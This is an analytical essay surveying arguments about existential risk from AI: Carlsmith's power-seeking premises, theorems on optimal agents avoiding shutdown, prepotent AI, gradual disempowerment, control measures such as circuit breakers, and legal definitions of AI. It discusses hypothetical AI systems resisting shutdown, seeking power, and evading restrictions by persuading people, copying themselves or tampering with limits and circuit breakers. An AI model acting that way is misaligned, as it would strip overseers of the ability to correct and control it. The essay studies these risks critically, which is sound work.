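Müller and Cannon considered two assumptions that might rescue the standard argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so a machine would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goal. The second is that a machine could see that its goal was wrong and still have no motive to change it. They thought that anyone who relied on either assumption should say so and defend it.

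Häggström accepts that his reply would mostly fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them would make such an agent act on them. The paperclip machine would then abandon paperclips for something better. He had argued that a machine that did this could never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. He now concedes that this argument was somewhat circular, because it assumed that a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind.

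People might not be safe even then. Bostrom discussed the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. A machine that acted on this might turn us into matter arranged to produce more pleasure per kilogram than a human brain does.

Häggström concludes that since we can't be sure the three claims are true, the risk is above zero, which is a very weak conclusion on its own. He thinks the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years is around 10 per cent, but refers readers to one of his books for the reasons. The three claims are about all sufficiently intelligent agents, so finding out whether a machine thinks as people do wouldn't settle whether the claims are true.

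### Carlsmith's version

The orthogonality thesis implies only that a harmful goal is possible. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) observes that warnings about superintelligence often also rely on instrumental convergence, which is supposed to explain why so many different goals would be dangerous. But the two ideas conflict to some extent. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) quotes Eric Drexler's point that if a machine can have any goal, it can have one for which survival and extra resources are useless. For example, a program whose only goal is to translate one page within the next minute has no use for a power station. The argument therefore depends on which goals machines are likely to have.

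Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, deals with likelihood directly. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties, described below.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
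4. Some of them will seek power and do a great deal of harm, perhaps more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated each premise's probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so he could multiply the results. He gave the first premise about 65 per cent and the whole argument about 5 per cent, so the other five together have a probability of roughly 8 per cent if the first is true. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10 per cent.

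The three properties are:

- Advanced capability. The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness. Its model is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or kept power over people and its surroundings.

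AlphaGo plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. A thermostat doesn't plan at all. A language model counts as planning only if it uses plans to choose its own outputs in pursuit of an objective, so writing an excellent business plan on request isn't enough.

Carlsmith's argument avoids the difficulty with the chess machine because strategic awareness is one of its conditions, so he doesn't have to derive a wide frame from skill at a game. His third premise is about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, so he doesn't need the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. He also allows that a system may reflect on its objectives and change them. Müller and Cannon could still argue that reflection makes harmful behaviour less likely, but that would lower one of his probabilities without making the argument invalid.

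Carlsmith says that his conditions don't require human-level AI or superintelligence, but they do compare the system's performance with people's. The system has to outperform the best humans at certain tasks, and it should match people at predicting, for example, what would follow if it resisted a shutdown. He also models planning on humans, such as someone who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. But he asks only that what the system does is close enough to planning for us to predict its behaviour in the same way, not that it uses the same process. This is much like Dennett's intentional stance.

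He considers describing the danger without words like "objective" and talking only about AI systems that cause catastrophes. But we would then need some other reason to expect catastrophes, and he thinks the argument is strongest if it assumes that the systems plan. Nuclear contamination, his example, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a system that plans could respond to each attempt to contain it.

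Comparing an AI's performance with a human's is therefore mainly a way to estimate their relative power, and not a very reliable one. A program that hacks slightly worse than the best human could be impossible to stop if a million copies were running, while one that persuades better than anyone could be harmless if it had no contact with people. Carlsmith himself doubts that any threshold of ability is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

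He also calls a popular analogy "suggestive, but far from airtight". The analogy is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because we are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than us might control ours. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can influence how they build machines.

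### A result without psychology

Some AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suggested that people worry about power-seeking machines because they attribute human drives to them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a reason to worry that doesn't involve drives.

Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. They ask what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions.

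Suppose a cleaning robot can reach any of three end states, where it then stays forever: switched off, parked in the kitchen or parked in the hall. Only its long-run average reward counts, so rewards along the way make no difference. The reward for each end state is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, with zero chance of a tie. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that being switched off is best is 1/3, and the probability that one of the parked states is best is 2/3.

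If there are n other end states besides shutdown, there are n + 1 in total, and each is equally likely to be best. The best one is something other than shutdown with probability

> n / (n + 1)

With 9 other end states, this is 90 per cent, and with 99 it is 99 per cent. The calculation doesn't assume that the robot fears being switched off or resembles a person in any way.

The general theorem doesn't require independent random rewards. If shutdown is best under some reward function, swapping the rewards for shutdown and another end state makes that other state best. Each arrangement of the rewards that favours shutdown can be paired in this way with one that favours another end state, so at least as many arrangements favour the other end states as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. For most reward functions, the best long-run policy avoids being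 eaten immediately, because a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different outcomes. Most of these reward functions are nothing like the game's real score.

They define the power of a state as, roughly, the best average reward an agent could earn from there, averaged over the possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

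States with more options tend to have more power, and moving towards them is often optimal, but not always. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" gives an example in which an action leading to a power of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while an action leading to a power of only 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3. The title's claim is therefore about certain environments, and isn't true by definition.

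### From optimal policies to trained systems

The result depends on how we count the states. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the simple case above has 9 ordinary end states and 991 in Dreamland, the best end state is in Dreamland with probability 991/1,000.

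If this is a good prediction, developers have an easy safety measure, because they can tell their machines about Dreamland. A defender of the theorem might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply. But the reply gives up the method of counting states, which the prediction about shutdown relied on.

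Developers also don't choose rewards at random. If they give shutdown the highest reward, shutdown is the best end state no matter how many others there are. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad gives the example of a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to assign the values so that he prefers a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

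Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take training into account. They consider all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that it learns one of them. They then prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it can in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad, since training can leave open how an agent would value situations it has never met. But we still need to know how likely training is to produce each of the remaining goals, which we can't learn by counting them.

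Trained systems also differ from the agents in the model. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks an agent can't fully observe its surroundings. They say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

An agent that avoids shutdown also need not try to take over the world. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for existential risk depends on the third claim, but the theorems are mostly about the first.

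To support the claim that advanced systems may show similar restraint, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it said it wouldn't. This is weak evidence about what a system would do if it could act. After Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on bad advice about cars, it suggested robbing a bank, so a model that gives a reassuring answer may not give the same one after further training.

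*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals but finds that this often predicts little, because in many situations none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others. The prediction is more useful for agents that have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. To know whether it applies to a particular system, we would have to find out how much power the system could gain.

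The theorems include no comparison between machines and people, but anyone who uses them to argue for existential risk has to compare the power of the two. In the model, the agent can choose or avoid shutdown, but in an office somebody else can press the switch. Turner and colleagues expect that optimal agents would generally stop us from switching them off "if physically possible". Whether it is possible depends on what the machine controls and who can get to the switch.

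## Risk defined by effects instead of intelligence

Some writers on AI risk begin by asking what a system would do to the world and whether anyone could stop it in time. They consider its intelligence later or not at all.

### The wrong purpose, and no time to correct it

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People who believed this often assumed they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

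His counterexample was a program that played draughts. Programs of this kind scored each possible move by weighing features such as the pieces won or lost. They stopped from time to time to work out which weights best matched winning games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the draughts program was clearly better than its programmer, and its tactics could be quite unforeseen.

Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he warned that this understanding could come too late to prevent a disaster, just as a driver may see an obstacle but hit it before she can brake. He also compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient can't stand up because he gets no information about their position. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help people who don't know when to press it.

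Wiener warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might fill up with bottles nobody will buy, and bankrupt its owner before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. A military machine that learned from a war game could do far more harm, because if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules at the expense of the nation's survival. Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we need to be quite sure we have given it the right purpose.

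These risks don't require a machine to be more intelligent than people. Wiener wrote that machines often outdo people at tasks without surpassing their intelligence. His point about speed concerns whether the machine finishes before anyone can respond, which is a comparison of power. He thought similar problems arise even when the machine is slower, as long as it and the people work on very different time scales.

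The bottle factory example, however, is a better argument for monitoring machines than for the claim that they are too fast for us. The owner had six months to visit the warehouse, and a weekly stock report would have warned him in time.

Wiener did compare machines to intelligent humans in one passage, about slavery. A Roman slaveholder wanted a slave who was both clever and obedient, but Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together, and that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their masters. He expected machines to become more dominant as they worked at a "higher psychological level". Someone could reject this comparison and still accept everything he wrote about the factory.

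### Prepotent AI

A bankrupt bottle maker is no danger to humanity. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote Wiener's warning and define a kind of AI with much larger effects. They call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions:

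- It is at least as impactful as humanity. The changes would be at least as significant as those people have made to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- It is unstoppable to humanity. No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all suddenly agreed to try. Merely changing the form it takes doesn't count as stopping it.

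Prepotent AI is roughly what the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, called "transformative AI", with the added condition that people can't stop it. Software that reorganised all the world's farms and factories would not be prepotent if governments could still withdraw it. Nor would a computer worm that nobody could remove but that only slowed down printers.

Critch and Krueger define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. The definition doesn't mention thought or goals, and the system doesn't have to be a single machine.

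Critch and Krueger avoided the word "superintelligence" for two reasons. Bostrom's definition includes general wisdom, and a system could be extremely dangerous without being wise. His argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable also relies on ideas such as instrumental convergence, which seem to assume that AI systems are roughly rational agents. They wanted to drop assumptions they didn't need and look for smaller sets of abilities that would be enough to pose the same risk.

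A system can be prepotent without killing anyone, so Critch and Krueger need a further argument to connect prepotence with extinction. They point out that people need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would deprive people of something they need. Critch and Krueger conclude that a prepotent system built without any effort to make it safe would probably leave the Earth uninhabitable, as a randomly chosen planet would be.

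This argument has the same weakness that Thorstad found in counting a robot's end states, because developers don't choose systems at random. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much work people put into safety, and they don't try to estimate it.

### Three abilities that might be enough

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI is probably possible, because they see no reason why evolution should have made people unbeatable at controlling their surroundings. They name three abilities that might each make a system prepotent.

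A system has **technological autonomy** if it can do independent research and engineering better than the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. Such a system might build prepotent systems, or its own industry might expand in ways that people could resist no better than wild animals can resist human industry.

This ability is measured against the performance of human science as a whole. As with the abilities on Carlsmith's list, the danger doesn't depend on surpassing human performance. A system that was worse at research than the world's scientists could still be unstoppable if one of its inventions spread too fast for anyone to respond.

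**Replication speed** is the ability to make copies and use up the Earth's physical resources too quickly for people to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare this with a virus that kills a large organism. The virus takes cells apart for material to make more viruses, and the host dies as a side effect. The virus can do this without being more intelligent than its host in any ordinary sense, because it only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past or overwhelming the immune system.

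Assessing the risk from a program's replication speed requires comparing how fast it spreads with how fast people can remove it. This doesn't depend on whether the program has a mind or how its skill compares with a human's. Suppose a program starts on 1,000 computers and the number doubles every day. Once people notice, they can clean 10,000 computers a day.

| Day | Computers affected if cleaning starts on day 3 | Computers affected if cleaning starts on day 4 |
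|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 34,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 58,000 |

The program is the same in both columns, but at that cleaning rate, a one-day delay determines whether people can remove it.

The virus example shows that something unintelligent can still be dangerous, but not that software could overwhelm humanity. A virus can kill its host without wiping out the species, and people can study it and design a vaccine. A virus also has everything it needs to copy itself inside the cell. Software may have the same on a networked computer, but to use up the Earth's physical resources it would need mines, factories and power stations that could run without people. Fast copying alone would probably make a program very hard to remove, but not prepotent.

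**Social acumen** is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger's example is the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to the influential words of one man at a time of political unrest. Words can therefore contribute to enormous harm without superhuman skill, though he also had a party, a police force and an army. Other countries eventually defeated him, so the example doesn't meet the second condition for prepotence.

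### Why the system alone can't settle it

Whether a system is prepotent depends on people's power as well as its own. Critch and Krueger describe how a system already in use could become a threat to human survival without changing, because a war had destroyed people's resources or their ability to coordinate. In another of their examples, one group deploys a powerful system that lacks a key ability. A second group then publishes an algorithm that provides this ability, and the first group's system finds and uses it. In both cases, an inspector with a complete procedural description of the system on the day of its release could have missed the danger.

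The second condition also depends on what people could do if they all agreed, so a technology that they could stop by cooperating isn't prepotent, even if they never cooperate. Critch and Krueger mention that countries keep emitting carbon for local economic reasons, despite the combined danger. They also recognise a category of AI that leads to extinction although people could have prevented it at every step, but they don't focus on it. A government can't set this category aside so easily, because getting people to cooperate is a large part of its job.

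### Evidence before deployment

Directly testing whether a system would be unstoppable means risking that it is. Critch and Krueger say we would need a rigorous scientific theory for recognising prepotence. Without one, developers might fail to check for it, reach the wrong answer, or release a harmless system that becomes prepotent later. Developers who keep rejecting systems that show dangerous abilities in tests may also end up selecting systems whose dangerous abilities the tests miss, even if there is no intention to deceive.

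Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, asked what a useful theoretical model of the danger would have to contain. They examined the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction, but took no position on whether it is true. The argument for it has four steps. People can't specify their values perfectly. A system with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to take its environment apart for resources. People depend on that environment. A powerful enough system could get around any restrictions on what it does.

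They explained their method with an invented dispute about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stays still can't test Bob's argument, however accurate it is in other ways. By the same reasoning, they listed features that a model of extinction risk must have:

- The things people care about can't be basic elements of the model. If the system simply chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", the difficulty of specifying values has disappeared.
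- The system must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. Crashing the boat in a racing game isn't enough.
- The model must include at least one of four ways round restrictions: other agents that react to the system, copies of itself, restrictions that are part of the world and so open to tampering, or effects its designers didn't know about.

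They illustrated the last feature with an imagined robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot might persuade someone outside to act for it, build a second robot that had not been given the order, or rub out the chalk.

The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality, and experts should be able to work out nearly optimal strategies and prove that they are nearly optimal. Satisfying all these requirements at once is hard. Experts can solve some versions of poker, but poker contains nothing to dismantle. The cleaning robot that illustrates Turner and colleagues' theorem is simple enough to solve but lacks most of the other features. The real world has all of those features, but nobody can work out provably near-optimal strategies for it.

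Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a rigorous theory might be extremely difficult to develop, and that experiments might require building increasingly powerful AI. Current scientific methods could therefore fail to detect the danger, if there is one. This limitation would not be evidence that AI is either dangerous or safe.

Kovarik and colleagues' conclusion is about agents that pursue a goal with unlimited skill, although they expect risks from whole social systems to be similarly hard to demonstrate. It applies less to the program that doubles every day, which needs no goal and which we can describe well enough by how fast it copies itself and how fast engineers remove it. Testers could measure both rates on an isolated network, but they still wouldn't know whether everyone in the world together could stop the program. Kovarik and colleagues do suggest that splitting the question into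 smaller parts could be informative, and regulators will probably have to rely on such partial evidence.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Krueger later worked on an argument for AI risk that doesn't depend on a machine seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. US consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP, and around 60 per cent of GDP is paid to workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Being needed gives people influence over these systems beyond what they exert deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy.

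Suppose AI systems take over most work:

1. Companies replace their staff because competitors have done so and cut their costs.
2. People earn less, so businesses have less reason to make what they want.
3. The government comes to depend on taxes on AI profits, and has less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue.
4. Companies use their profits to lobby against limits on AI.
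5. If the government supports people who have lost their incomes, they become dependent on it, which gives it economic leverage over them.

People could lose influence over the economy even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. In a milder version, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In an extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues would regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if people still lived well.

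In 2020, Critch and Krueger imagined something similar, with automated companies that mine, manufacture and trade with one another until people have nothing left to bargain with. Such an economy could be prepotent as a whole, even though no single person or company had decided to deploy it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Testing one model at a time would probably miss such a risk. The paper concludes that much of the work of managing it would come after development, in deciding how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

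The argument depends on comparing how well AI and people do the same work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with or outperform people at nearly all mental work, so people who lose their jobs may not find new ones as they did after earlier inventions. But price matters as well as quality. They note that people already use AI for stories and pictures that fall short of the best human work, because it is cheap and can tailor the results to each person. If a program wrote slightly worse reports at a hundredth of the cost, it could still replace the people who write them, regardless of how it works inside.

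One objection is that people would notice and resist. Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressure in one area spreads to others, as when companies use their profits to influence both governments and public opinion. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so imagine a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He stresses that people act on what they expect. Just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money, workers who expect to lose their influence might organise long before they lose it.

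Jedlička's criticism is reasonable, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider one form of resistance, government intervention, and argue that it can backfire. He also doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He thinks social conflict over AI could itself be one of the most serious disruptions.

### Keeping control of a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also focus on power, but conclude that people can keep control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species.

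*AI as Normal Technology* argues that people get their power from tools, not raw intelligence, and that the idea of superintelligence is incoherent because it conflates a system's capability with its power. For example, a program that produces brilliant military plans has no power to carry them out unless someone gives it weapons or people follow its advice.

The essay lists many ways to control AI besides giving it the right goals or having a person approve its actions. Several would have helped Wiener's factory owner. Monitoring would have shown him the growing stock of bottles. A circuit breaker, which stops a system when it passes a set limit, could have halted production once the warehouse held a month's unsold stock. Under the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions it needs, the software couldn't have ordered more glass without his approval. He could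 have used all of these without knowing how intelligent the software was.

These methods work best if people decide what a system is connected to. They are less useful against a program that has already copied itself onto strangers' computers. They also fail if the owner has a financial reason to switch them off, which is what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

### The evidence on which they part

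Both sides think that AI could transform society without a sudden leap in intelligence. They disagree about whether people will still do the work of controlling it.

Narayanan draws on the history of technology in a set of slides. He points out that most knowledge work now depends on the internet, which would have sounded crazy in its early days. Yet the internet's effects on productivity were small and took decades to appear. Some professions shrank drastically, but in the vast majority of jobs the internet helped people do their work. He predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, and cites the industrial revolution as an earlier case in which work changed almost completely.

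Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such precedents apply to AI. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to more complex ones, but AI may take over the complex ones too. Checking the work of AI systems is itself mental work. If AI can do it faster and more cheaply, a company that insists on human checks may lose business to one that doesn't.

No economy has ever run without human labour, so we can't settle this from history. But one of Narayanan's examples counts against the simple view that AI replaces workers once it matches their abilities. He says nobody seems to have identified a capability at which radiologists outperform AI, yet radiologists still have jobs. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

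The two views also differ on what counts as control. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives handing over most or all big decisions to AI. A defender of his view could say that such a chief executive is still in control because she can ignore the advice. Kulveit and colleagues would probably disagree, since they describe a similar future for politicians, who make the decisions in name but rely on AI recommendations about which laws to pass. We could find out who is right about a particular company by checking how often the chief executive overrules the AI, and whether the company can withstand the consequences when she does.

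Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP. Comparing companies would also help. If those with strict human oversight kept their customers as AI improved, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor, whereas if they steadily lost customers to rivals that had dropped such oversight, that would support Kulveit and colleagues. A fall in labour's share of income would be weaker evidence, because people might still own the machines or vote to tax them.

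*AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on LessWrong, predicts that Narayanan and Kapoor will turn out to be wrong about forecasting and persuasion, but says they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Of the two abilities, persuasion matters more for control. A system with the social acumen Critch and Krueger describe could talk people into giving up their resources, and might also talk an operator into raising a spending limit or switching off a circuit breaker.

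## Legal definitions of AI with and without human thought

Before a government can require a spending limit or a circuit breaker, it has to specify which programs the requirement covers. Some legislators have defined these programs by their likeness to people, and others by what the software does.

### Researchers and policy documents in 2019

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compares how AI researchers and policy documents define AI. It sorts the definitions using Russell and Norvig's table, which separates human standards from ideal ones and thinking from acting.

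In one survey, 98 researchers first judged whether six technologies were based on AI, without being given a definition. Most said yes for Apple's assistant Siri (93 per cent), automatic licence plate readers (80 per cent) and software that compares police booking photographs (74 per cent). They were divided on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60 per cent said was based on AI. Only 11 per cent said yes for an infrared camera, and none did for binoculars.

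Eighteen of these researchers also wrote their own definitions, and 72 per cent of the definitions used an ideal standard. The sample is tiny, and the two people who sorted the definitions initially agreed on only 56 per cent of them. But the result was similar in a second survey, where 86 researchers chose between four ready-made definitions and 65 per cent picked one with an ideal standard.

Krafft and colleagues analysed 40 documents on AI ethics and policy from governments, companies and other organisations. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the policy definitions they found, 57 per cent emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 62 per cent of the policy definitions, compared with 28 per cent of researchers' own definitions.

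These results don't show that researchers define AI by its procedures. One of the "ideal" examples in the second survey was the European Commission's phrase "systems that display intelligent behaviour", which doesn't mention a method. The word search is also crude. Krafft and colleagues recommend a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, that includes the phrase "human-defined objectives". The search would have counted this as a comparison with people, although the phrase only concerns who sets the goals.

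Krafft and colleagues worried that human-like definitions would draw lawmakers' attention towards imagined future machines and away from existing tools such as licence-plate readers. More of the researchers they surveyed did see present harms such as discrimination as relevant to AI (83 per cent) than threats to humanity's existence (42 per cent). But the study didn't test whether a document's definition of AI changed what its authors chose to regulate.

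A later survey suggests that the human comparison is still common. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 law review article, examined a hundred laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Of the 68 that defined AI, 36, or about half, defined it partly as mimicking people. The African Union's strategy, for example, refers to computer systems that simulate "the processes of natural intelligence exhibited by humans". The proportion is close to the figure for 2019, but the two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because Weitzel counted every element of a definition, while Krafft and colleagues counted only its main emphasis.

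### One loan, three programs

To see what difference the wording makes, suppose that a bank could refuse a loan in any of three ways:

- A loan officer writes a spreadsheet formula that displays "refuse" if an applicant's rent is more than 40 per cent of her income.
- A credit-scoring model calculates the probability that she won't repay, using weights that a training program fitted to 200,000 earlier loans. The bank refuses if the result is above 10 per cent.
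- A language model reads her application, looks her up in a credit database and emails her a refusal.

The US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019 defines AI by several alternative criteria, and a system needs to meet only one. A system qualifies, for instance, if it can learn from experience and improve with data, or if it performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight. It also qualifies if it solves tasks that require human-like perception, cognition or planning, if it is designed to think or act like a human (the act includes neural networks here), or if it is designed to act rationally.

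The credit-scoring model and the language model count, because training programs fitted them to data. The formula probably doesn't, but a lawyer could argue that judging a borrower is a task that requires human-like cognition. If Congress had left out the alternatives that mention humans, the act would still cover the two trained systems, and there would be less doubt about the formula.

Congress used a different definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Act follows the OECD's 2019 wording and defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. The loan officer's formula fits this wording, since the bank has an objective and "refuse" is a recommendation. But the Act adds that AI systems build models through automated analysis and use them to work out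 options. The loan officer came up with the 40 per cent limit herself, so the addition probably excludes her formula.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act defined AI partly by technique. Software counted as AI if its developers used a method on an attached list and it produced outputs, such as predictions, for objectives set by humans. The list had three groups: machine learning, methods based on logic and stored knowledge, and statistical, search and optimisation methods.

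The EU dropped the list before it adopted the Act in 2024. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as decisions, recommendations or text. It must be designed to operate with some level of autonomy, and it may adapt after deployment. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people.

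The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on this definition exclude ordinary spreadsheet software and some uses of long-established methods. They mention logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of details about a person into a probability. Banks have long used it for credit scores. It may therefore be unclear whether a simple credit score of this kind falls under the definition, even though the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

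Here is how the three programs come out on a plain reading of each text, though a court might disagree:

| | Spreadsheet formula | Credit-scoring model | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act for 2019 | Probably not AI | AI | AI |
| US statute of 2020 | Probably not AI | AI | AI |
| EU proposal of 2021 | Arguable | AI | AI |
| EU AI Act, with its recitals and guidelines | Not AI | AI, but doubtful if the method is very simple | AI |

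All four texts cover the language model, whether or not they mention human thought. The EU also has a separate category for the general-purpose models on which such systems run. Simple programs, such as a logistic regression that scores loan applications, are harder to classify, and comparing them with people doesn't help.

The language model raises a different problem because it is unclear where the system ends. Weitzel notes that none of the laws and policies he reviewed defines "system". His example is a program for hiring outdoor workers that needs a weather app to estimate how many to hire. Hiring is a high-risk use in the EU, so the makers of the weather app might have duties they know nothing about. The same could be true of the bank's credit database. A legislator could address this by specifying which connections matter, such as those through which the program receives personal data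 or sends decisions.

### The sundial test

Weitzel mainly objects that most legal definitions of AI cover far too much. He tests them with a sundial, which is designed on scientific principles and turns information about the sun's angle into new information about the time. If "infer" means deriving new information from an input, a sundial infers. By his count, a quarter of the jurisdictions define AI in a way that would include it.

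He thinks the EU definition has the same problem with software, and that it covers Microsoft Word and the game Minecraft. Requiring autonomy doesn't narrow it much. If someone asks a computer to fill the screen with a picture of a dog, it sets the colour of about two million pixels without further input, which is arguably "some degree" of independence.

To prevent this, the EU's recitals add that inference goes beyond "basic data processing". Weitzel calls that incoherent. Turing showed that a very simple machine, which reads and changes one symbol at a time on a paper tape, can carry out any computation that a computer can, so even the largest language model is just a large amount of basic data processing.

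This argument resembles what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is denying that a system has an ability just because each of its operations is simple. Two programs can consist of the same simple steps and still differ in a way that matters to the law. In the bank example, an officer chose the 40 per cent limit, while a training program set the weights in the credit-scoring model. An inspector can check who or what set a rule without deciding whether either program reasons.

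Weitzel suggests replacing "inference" with machine learning if the aim is to regulate the most powerful systems. This definition would describe a procedure and exclude sundials. But it would also exclude the spreadsheet formula, and an applicant rejected using that formula may have just as good a reason to want an explanation.

A definition that covers too much also does less harm if the conditions that trigger legal duties are narrow. The heaviest duties in the EU Act depend on what people use a system for, such as recruiting staff, marking exams or assessing creditworthiness. Calling Minecraft an AI system imposes few duties on its makers as long as nobody uses it for such purposes. Weitzel accepts that loose boundaries are unlikely to matter much unless one of the connected systems is high-risk. His sundial example is therefore good evidence that the definition does little to separate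 AI from other technology, but weaker evidence that the Act will burden harmless products.

### Why likeness to people doesn't narrow it well

Weitzel argues that defining AI by comparison with humans would exclude the wrong things, even though it would rule out a sundial. Governments want to regulate these systems because they are powerful, and likeness to people is a poor guide to power. Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA seemed human to many users, but its script filled only a page and a half. A program that was superb at something people do badly might not seem human at all.

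Weitzel makes a similar point about performance. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Weitzel says that machines had taken over most of the valuable work of 1700 by 1901, and that few people would take "smart as a plow" as a compliment. The comparison works only if we ignore "highly autonomous", because a plough needs a farmer. But it shows that such a definition depends on which year's work we count.

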